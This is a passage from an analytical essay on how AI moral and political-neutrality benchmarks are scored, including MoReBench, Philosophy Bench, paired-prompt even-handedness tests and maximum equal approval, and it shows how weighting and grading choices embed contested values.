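Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of cases. Some test honesty, and others are harm trade-offs, in which every option hurts someone. In this invented example, model A gives the labelled answer in 90 per cent of the honesty cases and 60 per cent of the harm trade-offs. Model B gives it in 60 per cent of the honesty cases and 85 per cent of the harm trade-offs. If honesty makes up a share w of the total score, then

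A = 0.90w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.30w

B = 0.60w + 0.85(1 − w) = 0.85 − 0.25w

A leads only if 0.55w is more than 0.25, which means that w has to exceed about 45 per cent.

| Share given to honesty | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 70.0 | 76.7 | B |
| 40% | 72.0 | 75.0 | B |
| 50% | 75.0 | 72.5 | A |
| 60% | 78.0 | 70.0 | A |

Giving each kind half the score is still a choice. It assumes that ten more points on honesty are worth as much as ten more points on harm trade-offs, and someone who thinks preventing harm matters more has as much reason to reject a 50 per cent share for honesty as a 60 per cent share. There are also several ways to weight things equally, and they can produce different leaders. If the benchmark has 200 honesty cases and 300 harm trade-offs and every case counts the same, honesty gets 40 per cent of the score and B leads. If the two categories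 count the same, A leads. If the designers split the harm trade-offs into physical and emotional harm, and B does equally well on both, giving the three categories equal weight puts B ahead again.

*MORU*, a benchmark of "generalized moral compassion", averages each model's scores across its graders and then across several dimensions. The models do well on dimensions such as harm minimisation and respect for human autonomy, but all are weak on intellectual humility and on precaution towards novel entities. A designer who thought humility mattered most would report much lower scores from the same answers. Seven of the models score between about 67 and 75 overall, so modest changes in the weights could also change their ranking if their strengths differ.

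The weights don't affect the ranking if one model does better on every dimension. Otherwise, designers can avoid choosing weights by publishing the separate scores, but a firm that will deploy only one model then has to weigh the dimensions itself. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning disagreements into something portable, such as a score or a ranked list. A buyer who sees only that A beat B by 75 to 72.5 can't tell whether her own weights would reverse the ranking.

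### What a rule does with dissent

Suppose 100 people judge the hospital item. Seventy say the assistant should tell the truth and 30 say it should tell the comforting lie. The designers record this split accurately, so nobody disputes the data. They then run the item many times on a model that tells the truth with probability p and otherwise lies.

If 70% of people choose a truthful reply over a lie, a model that tells the truth with probability p can be scored in two ways. Majority accuracy counts the truthful reply as correct and the lie as incorrect, so the model's expected score is p. Distribution matching rewards the model for dividing its answers as the people did, for example with the score 1 − |p − 0.7|.

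| Model | Majority accuracy | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 100 | 70 |
| Tells the truth 70% of the time | 70 | 100 |

Designers might try to treat everyone equally by drawing one of the 100 people at random for each reply and checking whether the model agrees with that person, but this rule still rewards a model for ignoring the 30. If the model sides with the majority with probability p, its expected agreement is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. A model that always sides with the majority scores 70%, while one that sides with them 70% of the time, matching the split, scores 58%.

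*Position* describes newer benchmarks that test whether models capture the distribution of moral opinion in a population instead of converging on one answer. As with Delphi's predictions, a good match is evidence that a model can predict people's moral opinions, but not evidence of what the assistant should do.

Majority accuracy counts dissent as error. That makes sense if the majority is more likely to be right, or if a vote ought to settle the matter. Someone who thinks the 30 are reasonable people with a claim to be represented may prefer distribution matching. But a model that matched the distribution here would lie to three grieving daughters in ten, chosen at random, a policy that none of the 100 people recommended. Perhaps a minority is owed an explanation of its view when someone asks about the ethics of such lies, and neither rule gives credit for that.

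How much weight dissent deserves also depends on what the dissenters believe. If 30 per cent of a population would turn away a Roma tenant, few people would want an assistant to recommend doing so three times in ten. A designer who matches the distribution of opinion on comforting lies but not on Roma tenants has judged one minority view reasonable and the other prejudiced. Most of us would agree with that judgement, but she can't derive it from the percentages.

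### False approval and false condemnation

Graders often can't be sure what an assistant has done. Suppose it tells the daughter, "The nurses looked after him all night." This is true, but she may take it to mean that he wasn't in pain. A grader has to decide whether the reply is misleading enough to fail.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face a similar decision whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists. LaCroix uses this problem, known as inductive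 risk, in his argument about benchmarks.

A grader of AI conduct can err by passing unacceptable conduct (a false approval) or by failing acceptable conduct (a false condemnation). Let q be the probability that a reply is acceptable, a the loss from a false approval and c the loss from a false condemnation. The expected loss is (1 − q)a from passing the reply and qc from failing it, so the grader should pass it only if q is greater than a/(a + c). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90 per cent if a false approval is nine times as bad as a false condemnation.

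The threshold for passing can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one assistant gives ten replies like the one about the nurses, and the grader is 80 per cent confident that each is acceptable. Another gives six plainly honest replies, each of which the grader is 95 per cent confident is acceptable, and four dubious ones, each at 30 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the first assistant passes ten times and the second six. At 90 per cent, the first never passes and the second still passes six times.

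Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will act on them. Rudner had already objected to this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 per cent has to accept that 80 per cent is the right figure. That objection seems weaker for AI evaluation, because a grader can give a rough figure without deciding how bad it would be to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. But under Jeffrey's proposal someone else still has to make the value judgement, such as a regulator who must decide whether a probability of 80 per cent is enough to license the assistant.

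Rudner's argument supports the claim that scoring is value-laden, but it doesn't show that every threshold reflects a *disputed* moral position. People who disagree about comforting lies might agree that a medical assistant should face a stricter threshold than a chatbot that writes birthday poems. They will disagree about a threshold when they disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Someone who thinks deceiving the bereaved is a grave wrong will fear wrongly approving a response, while someone who worries about cold, overcautious assistants will fear wrongly condemning one.

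### MoReBench and the grading of reasons

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid grading verdicts in *MoReBench* by grading a model's reasoning instead, since people can defend different answers to a dilemma. In 59 per cent of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the others, the model decides how to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

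Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. Two experts could agree that telling the daughter something false is a fault but weight it at −3 and −1, and so grade the same reply differently.

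A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues chose it after comparing several models' decisions with those of human experts on 7,176 pairs of responses and criteria. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 77.5 out of 100 against 76.3, but cost about 80 times as much. GPT-oss-120b can only mark a criterion as met or not met, so Rudner's problem comes up again at every criterion.

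The main results are grades of the models' thinking traces on 500 scenarios. A thinking trace is the intermediate text a model produces before its final reply, though for closed models such as GPT-5 it is generally a summary of that text. The table shows how often 14 models satisfied the criteria, by meeting the positive ones and avoiding the negative ones.

| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied |
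|---|---|---|
| Identifying moral considerations | 39% | 52.7% |
| Logical process (integrating the considerations) | 24% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16% | 50.1% |
| Clear process | 13% | 53.6% |
| Harmless outcome | 8% | 81.1% |

The models were good at avoiding harmful advice but satisfied fewer than half of the criteria on integrating considerations. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

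Because the score adds up criteria, a dimension with more criteria tends to count for more. If we weight each dimension's published score by its share of the criteria, ignoring the weights of individual criteria, DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-5-mini by about 62.5 to 61.8. If we weight the five dimensions equally, GPT-5-mini wins by 65.9 to 64.7. DeepSeek-R1 is better at noticing and integrating considerations, and GPT-5-mini is better at helping the person find a way forward, so which is the better moral adviser depends partly on which of these matters more.

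The adjustment for length changes the ranking more. Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, so Chiu and colleagues also report the score divided by the average response length in thousands of characters. A model that scores 60 with responses averaging 2,000 characters drops to 30, while one that scores 45 with an average of 1,000 characters stays at 45. A small or mid-sized model leads in each of the five model families without the adjustment, but the largest model leads in four of them with it.

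This is a real reversal with the same cases and criteria, but it isn't obviously a moral one, because a strict deontologist and a consequentialist could easily agree on how long a response should be. Still, Chiu and colleagues defend the adjustment partly on the ground that people have to decide moral dilemmas in limited time, which is a view about good deliberation. Some philosophers also think that a decent person sometimes acts without deliberating, and that stopping to reason would be "one thought too many". Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* uses that phrase in describing how moral behaviour and moral reasoning can diverge.

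Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the criteria favour particular conclusions. For 30 scenarios, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite actions. The two sets of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging, although 30 scenarios are too few to rule out a modest bias, and biases in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages. The test also only covers bias about which action a response recommends. Under the harmlessness criteria, for example, responses lose points for illegal advice, and someone who believes that people may break unjust laws could object to this rule whatever the scenario. In *Blind Refusal*, a different evaluation by Lazar and his collaborators, refusing to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule counts as a failure. The same behaviour could plausibly lose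 a model points on one evaluation and earn it points on the other.

### Listing considerations and weighing them

*Position* objects that *MoReBench* does not properly separate mentioning a consideration from using it. A model could list the daughter's grief, her father's dignity and the risk that she reads the record, recommend something unrelated to any of them, and still meet several criteria. A model that weighed all three without spelling them out might meet none. *Position* adds that the length adjustment makes this worse, because a minimal response can score well by satisfying the criteria while hiding the reasoning. The benchmark does have criteria for integration, and the low scores on them suggest that they exclude some responses that only list considerations. But the judge looks for signs of integration in the text and can't tell whether a consideration affected the decision.

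Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, agree that good moral reasoning doesn't mean listing as many considerations as possible, but they conclude that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are, because the experts wrote criteria while the models did a different task, writing open-ended analyses. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 scenarios, the models' lists captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts' lists contained. The models' open-ended analyses of the same scenarios had scored 68 to 72.

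They also found many of the experts' criteria too specific. Under the instructions for writing criteria, each should reflect what most good responses would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this requirement and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44 per cent of the criteria. On the same responses, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and GPT-5.4 itself moved from ninth place to fifth.

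These results show how much a score can depend on the strictness of the criteria, but they are weaker evidence that the models reason well. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86 per cent of the experts' content, nearly as much as GPT-5.4, a leading one, so the measure may be testing whether models can produce long lists of relevant points. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. They also point out that without a human baseline for the open-ended task, nobody knows whether a score of 60 per cent is better or worse than a person's.

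The rewriting also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6. More general criteria are easier for people with different moral views to accept, but they distinguish less between the models, which fits step 3 of the sceptical argument.

Zhu and Lazar suggest that models could write future criteria under human supervision. This would probably shift the benchmark's moral emphasis toward honesty, even if nobody had decided that it should. When Zhu and Lazar compared the models' criteria with the experts' on 100 scenarios, they found 185 about deception or manipulation that only the models had listed and 23 that only the experts had.

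### Philosophy Bench and scores without a better end

A scoring rule can also describe a model's moral outlook without ranking it. Philosophy Bench, which Benedict Brady and Matt Mandel released in 2026, gives models 100 everyday scenarios and places their responses on a scale from consequentialist to deontological. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor wants to bypass a cancer study's protocol to enrol a minor. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the responses by majority vote.

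According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, recent Claude models are the most deontological. Opus 4.7 carries out only 24 per cent of requests that would violate a deontological principle, and it differs most from other models on honesty. Grok 4.2 is the most consequentialist of the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's outlook changes most when it is instructed to reason in one way or the other. Instructions to reason deontologically make models much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments, while instructions to reason consequentially have a weaker effect.

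A scoring rule can place models on a scale without marking any position as correct. A deontologist and a consequentialist could both use the results, just as voters of different parties can both use a chart of where the candidates stand. In that respect, the rule commits its users to less than one that awards points for the right answer. But using it still assumes that the most important difference between models lies along that scale, and a virtue ethicist might care more about whether a refusal was kind or self-righteous.

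The benchmark also depends on a view about what counts as consequentialist. The Decoder reports that Grok carries out ethically charged requests with little moral reflection. A consequentialist would refuse a request that did more harm than good, so a model that just obeys its users may look consequentialist when it isn't following any moral theory. The benchmark also reports error rates, such as 12.8 per cent for the GPT-5 family, and these require a standard for what counts as a mistake.

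The graders' vote has the same problem as majority accuracy. If two graders classify a reply as rule-breaking and the third doesn't, the result omits the third grader's view. Two of the graders, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the models tested, so the scale depends partly on the judgement of systems it is meant to describe.

### Consistency

If designers can't agree on the right answers, they could score models on consistency instead. *TrolleyBench* does this by asking follow-up questions, some of which contradict the original dilemma, and measuring how much the answers conflict or vary. A model that always lies to the daughter and one that never does could both be perfectly consistent.

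Lazar distinguishes three properties that such tests can measure. A model is consistent in the narrow sense if it gives the same output for the same input. It is robust if its output stays the same when the input changes in a morally irrelevant way. It is coherent if its judgements about relevantly different cases make sense together.

Narrow consistency requires the least moral judgement, but it still requires some. One of *TrolleyBench*'s measures uses entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model's answers are spread. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits. The model that got full marks for matching the distribution, by telling the truth 70 per cent of the time and lying 30 per cent, has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. Designers who penalise this variation have decided that an assistant should have one settled view,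 even on a question that divides the public.

To score robustness, designers must decide which changes to a test item are morally irrelevant. Suppose the daughter asks for comfort in one version of the hospital item and asks only whether he suffered in another. One model lies only in the first version, and another tells the truth in both. The model that changed its answer fails if the designers consider her request irrelevant. But if they think the request makes a comforting lie acceptable, that model responded to a morally relevant difference, and the other may have missed it.

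This problem also affects the most prominent proposal for better tests, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. According to the UAB Reporter, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. It recommends varying many details of each scenario, both relevant and irrelevant, and using new scenarios that models can't have memorised. Such a test could expose a model that merely repeats plausible advice. But to score it, designers must decide which details matter, and people who disagree about comforting lies will decide differently.

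Designers can avoid some of this by taking the list from the model itself. Lazar and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each gradually increasing a feature that makes an outcome better or worse. Models ordered the rungs as expected about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked each model to choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model that ranks one rung above another should choose the higher rung over the same alternative at least as often as it chooses the lower one. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this test, and a base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10 per cent.

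Hardly anyone's moral view conflicts with requiring a model's preferences to be coherent, so coherence is a good candidate for a neutral scoring rule. But a model with thoroughly cruel preferences could get full marks if it always preferred more cruelty to less. Lazar values coherence because it makes an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations easier to predict. That is a reason to measure it, but a user would still need a moral standard to judge whether the predictable behaviour was good.

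### A range of acceptable answers

Designers could instead accept several answers to each case. Lazar takes this approach because he thinks, following Rawls, that a liberal democracy has to expect deep moral disagreement. He and his colleagues assess whether a response is reasonable, not whether it matches an objectively right judgement. To be reasonable, a response must be well reasoned and fall within a socially acceptable range.

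This removes some disputed choices. Two people who disagree about the best reply to the daughter may still agree that a gentle truth and a tactful evasion are acceptable and that a reply that mocks her is not. If the designers pass the first two replies and fail the third, both people can accept the result without giving up a moral view.

The designers still have to decide where the range ends, including whether the lie falls within it. If they include it, people who think it a serious wrong will say that the test passes deceivers, and excluding it means adopting the strict view. They could set a numerical cutoff, such as accepting any answer that at least a quarter of the public supports. With 30 per cent in favour, the lie would be acceptable under that cutoff but not under a cutoff of one third. The one-quarter cutoff would also allow turning away the Roma tenant if 30 per cent of the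 local population supported it.

For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to live on fair terms with others whom they regard as free and equal, so a prejudice can be unreasonable however many people share it. Designers who use his idea can exclude the landlord without a poll, but they have to make a moral judgement that some people would reject, including those who don't regard everyone as equal.

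Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may need their own evaluations, perhaps developed through a global initiative. Each culture could then set its own range of acceptable answers, but somebody would have to decide which range applies when a daughter in one country asks about her father's death in another. People within one culture also disagree. A vegan and a butcher on the same street may accept different answers about eating meat.

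Designers can make the boundary less controversial by widening the range of passing answers, but they then learn less from the score. If the truth, the evasion and the lie all pass on the hospital item, followers of almost any standard can accept the result, but assistants that treat the daughter very differently get the same score.

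## Evaluations designed not to take sides

Designers can stop marking moral answers as right or wrong, instead of widening the range of answers that pass. Step 4 of the sceptical argument is that no evaluation of AI morality is neutral, so a single neutral one would refute it. The best candidates either test whether a model treats opposing sides equally or describe the model's opinions without grading them. Most concern politics, where developers have reasons to want to be seen as impartial. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors.

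### The same request from both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model paired prompts, which are two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives. One pair might request an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending the Republican alternative. An even-handed model helps equally with both.

According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the designers drew 150 topics from 60 broad categories of US politics, such as police reform and abortion. Each topic had two opposing positions. The designers combined the topics with nine types of task, including arguing for a position and telling a funny story in support of it, to produce 1,350 pairs of prompts.

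Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades each pair of responses by deciding whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories on creativity and execution. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader's probability for "similarly helpful" is above 50 per cent, and a model's score is its percentage of even-handed pairs. The grader also checks separately for refusals and for responses that acknowledge opposing views.

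Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. These scores aren't entirely comparable, because the Claude models ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none.

The designers can run this test without deciding who is right about healthcare. If they swapped the two positions in every pair, an unbiased grader would give each model the same score. The hospital item lacks this symmetry, because swapping "right" and "wrong" on its label would reverse the result.

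The grader may be biased, however. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges strongly favour their preferred stance on topics without a consensus. A grader that favours gun control might score an essay supporting it above an equally good essay opposing it. Anthropic checked for such problems by comparing graders, and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of pairs. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. Even graders that agreed perfectly could share a bias.

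The graders also applied different standards of equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even when one response merely noted that the issue was complex or one essay was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as failing. The difference affected Llama 4's score most, so how biased Llama looks depends partly on which grader's standard one accepts.

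OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation that instead varies the slant of the question. It has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. In the neutral prompt on the US border, the user asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while in the charged conservative one the user says the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking grades the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1. It penalises a model for dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's rhetoric, presenting political opinions as its own, covering one side selectively, or refusing without a valid reason.

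The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference responses OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but politically slanted questions are rare, so that figure is weak evidence of how the model answers them.

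Other tests give a different impression. The Washington Post put political questions to several chatbots in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93 per cent. These results don't contradict the companies' figures, because the models and questions were different. But depending on which test she read about, a buyer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's models are close to objective or that they lean clearly to the left.

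### When equal treatment is wrong

To test for equal treatment, designers first need a list of controversies and the sides in each. Anthropic took its topics from current American politics, and OpenAI took many of its own from the platforms of the major US parties. Such lists tend to leave out questions on which the parties agree. For example, neither party wants to abolish animal farming, so a model that always assumed eating meat is acceptable could score very well, although many of the philosophers surveyed lean towards vegetarianism or veganism. Pairing two opposing sides also leaves out other positions, such as that of a voter who rejects both parties' healthcare policies. Anthropic acknowledges that its test focuses on the United States and gives every topic the same weight, regardless of how much the public cares about it.

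Some questions don't belong in a test of even-handedness. A test that demanded equally persuasive essays for and against slavery would penalise a model for writing a stronger essay against it. Even on a topic that does belong, one side may have better evidence. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in the two responses is similarly strong, so a model could lose points for accurately reporting that the research mostly supports one policy.

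American broadcasters faced this problem under the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that such neutrality risks giving fringe views equal airtime, and that many people believe the rule led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics altogether.

Equal treatment can also be impossible when a model has to act. An assistant could write equally good essays for and against comforting lies, but it would still have to answer the grieving daughter. If it told her that people disagree about whether she should hear the truth, it would describe the debate fairly, but she would guess at once that her father had suffered, which is what people who favour the lie want to keep from her.

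### Maximum equal approval

Anthropic and OpenAI let a grader decide what counts as equal treatment. In 2025, Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI proposed asking the people on each side instead. His definition of neutrality, maximum equal approval, allows a model to persuade users as long as both sides find its answer fair. He rejected a simpler definition, under which a neutral model never changes anyone's mind. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but it would then have an incentive to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever a user was about to be persuaded.

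Stray and colleagues state the definition formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of a response. They exclude any response if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining responses, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

In this invented example, a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, and a model could give any of five responses.

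| Response | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for legalisation | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| An overview that leans in favour | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| One paragraph for each side | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| The case against legalisation | 45% | 78% | 33 |
| A refusal | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but both prefer the two paragraphs, so the first step eliminates the refusal. The other four responses are on the frontier, and the two paragraphs win because the gap in approval between the sides is zero. The result doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. If 70 per cent of the public were supporters, the favourable overview would please about 70 per cent of everyone (0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 62), compared with 66 per cent for the two paragraphs. The overview would therefore win if people, rather than sides, were counted equally. Stray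 and colleagues mention that one could instead make approval proportional to the size of each side.

The result depends on who counts as a side. Suppose that of every 100 opponents of legalisation, 80 fear that doctors will put pressure on disabled people, and 20 believe that life belongs to God. The paragraph against legalisation mentions only the first group's reason. If 64 of the 80 and 2 of the 20 approve of the response, 66 per cent of opponents approve overall and the response looks perfectly balanced. Counting the religious opponents as a third side would show that only 10 per cent of them approve.

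Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 divisive US issues with 7,434 American participants. They defined the sides of each issue with one survey question. On abortion, for instance, they separated people who want it legal in all or most cases from those who want it illegal in all or most cases. They took 200 prompts from Reddit, collected eight responses to each, and had participants rate their approval. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

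Every issue had a response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The most successful type gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. It averaged 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, and was the maximum equal approval response on 12 of the 20 issues. One-sided responses scored only slightly higher with the side they agreed with, at about 0.75, and below 0.50 with the other. GPT-5.4's ordinary responses scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives. Grok's were almost perfectly balanced on average, but only because it leaned left on some issues and right on others. On 19 of the 20 issues, another response did better with one side without doing worse with the other.

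This is good evidence that people who disagree about policy can agree about what makes a fair answer. But not everybody accepts that both sides should be heard. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side, and Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

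For that participant, the test assumes a disputed standard. Stray and colleagues defend the standard by appealing to Mill and Rawls, and to the practical value of a source of information that both sides trust. They don't claim that every AI system should be neutral. They also limit the test to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and leave out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. That seems wise, since both sides could approve of a false answer. But this limit means the researchers must first decide which disputes are about values.

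### Approximating neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) is the most direct attack on all these efforts. It argues that political neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, that a moderate view is still a political position, and that staying silent tends to help whoever is already stronger. It also argues that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. On the technical side, people with views of their own select the training data and rate the responses.

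These arguments vary in how much they support the sceptic. The argument that silence helps the stronger side is about the effects of silence, not about what a test assumes. The point about moderates refutes the view that neutrality means the political centre, but a response can report both sides' reasons without endorsing a compromise. The argument from tolerance is more relevant, because it identifies a value that every test of even-handedness relies on. It shows that such a test can't be neutral between all possible moral standards, though the test could still be neutral between the standards of its actual users if they all accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that a kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

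They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems on the market.

| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | declining to answer | can keep people from learning their rights |
| Avoidance | giving related information instead of an answer | can seem to endorse the status quo |
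| Reasonable pluralism | presenting all reasonable views | somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | labelling an answer as biased | the answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | treating all users and similar topics alike | ignores individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | mirroring the user's own bias | can reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | documenting a system's biases | doesn't remove them |
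| Neutrality through diversity | having many systems with different biases | users may get contradictory answers |

The techniques can conflict. A system that mirrors each user can't also treat all users alike, so developers who want to approximate neutrality have to decide which kind matters most in a given context.

Fisher and colleagues also tested four models, and first had to decide which technique suited each kind of question. They wanted several viewpoints on ordinary political opinions, but a direct answer on rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered the rights questions directly 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on them 68.8 per cent of the time, which counted against it. A test that rewarded balance on every question would have favoured Claude. The researchers call their choices subjective. Most readers will probably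 agree that a model needn't present the case for torture, but some governments would dispute parts of the Declaration.

Fisher and colleagues recommend that developers provide a "political nutrition label" for each country and language, listing a system's leanings on several dimensions and possible sources of bias, such as the training data and the make-up of the development team. They also want companies and governments to encourage a wider range of political viewpoints among AI systems through voluntary codes and policies that promote competition and transparency. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, calls for research into which approximations of neutrality are feasible and which users value.

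### Putting models on a map

Like Philosophy Bench's scale from consequentialist to deontological, a map of opinions can describe models without ranking them. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that The Economist gave 25 models the questionnaire of the World Values Survey, a research project that compares cultures in more than a hundred countries. One question is whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The Economist then placed the models on the survey's cultural map, alongside the countries.

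The map's horizontal axis runs from "survival values", which give priority to economic and physical security, to "self-expression values", which include tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion and family, to secular ones. All the models except Talkie, which was trained on texts published before 1931, were in the right half, towards self-expression. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash were further right than even Sweden. Talkie was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

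The map doesn't rank any country's values above another's, so a Swedish atheist and a Nigerian bishop could both use it to find out which models share their outlook. Stray and colleagues observe of such tests in general that nobody has argued that the zero point of an opinion test or the distribution of human opinion is neutral, though readers may be tempted to treat the centre of the map, or their own country, as neutral.

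The choice of questions and axes still depends on a view about which differences matter. Each axis combines several opinions into one position. If one model were devout but accepted abortion, and another were irreligious but opposed it, averaging the two answers could put both models at the same point on the axis. A Catholic who cares about both faith and abortion would want to know the difference. Other researchers have used different axes. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that gave models statements from Danish election quizzes and mapped the models by economic left and right and by libertarian and authoritarian values. Neither map would show other differences, such as whether a model lies to bereaved people.

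A model may also lack a single position to plot. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave four models 260 World Values Survey items in English and two forms of written Chinese, and found that the answers clustered more by language than by model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused questions from two political quizzes. Anyone plotting the models' positions then has to leave those answers out or decide what a refusal means.

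### A test that names its point of view

The evaluation company Vals AI has been more open about its point of view. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports the company's test of Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. A response has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, supports government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Scores run from −1 for the least pro-China to +1 for the most.

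The named perspective can affect how a response is classified. If a model wrote that Beijing firmly censors the press to preserve social harmony, a party official might read this as praise and a Western liberal as criticism. The definition uses the liberal's reading, so a reader who supports the Chinese government can't simply reverse the scale to find the models she would like best. She could still accept the part of the definition about agreement with official positions.

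Zero on this scale isn't neutral either. Mixed answers score zero, even on factual questions where a mixed answer may be wrong. Readers can score refusals as 0 or +1, or leave them out. If a model gives four critical answers, two mixed ones, two pro-China ones and two refusals, counting the refusals as zero gives an average of −0.2, counting them as +1 gives 0, and excluding them gives −0.25. The +1 option treats a refusal as deference to Beijing, which is plausible for a model that answers similar questions about other governments but less so for one that avoids politics altogether.

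Ozerov found that Chinese models sometimes criticise China sharply, and that most models are more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. Requiring yes-or-no answers also changed the results, sometimes substantially. A firm deploying a model in English in the United States would therefore learn more from results for that setting than from an overall average.

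Vals AI states its perspective, so readers who don't share it know where they might classify answers differently. Classifying a multiple-choice answer for The Economist's map requires no such perspective, but readers can't tell from a model's position on the map which values the questionnaire left out.

### How much these designs still assume

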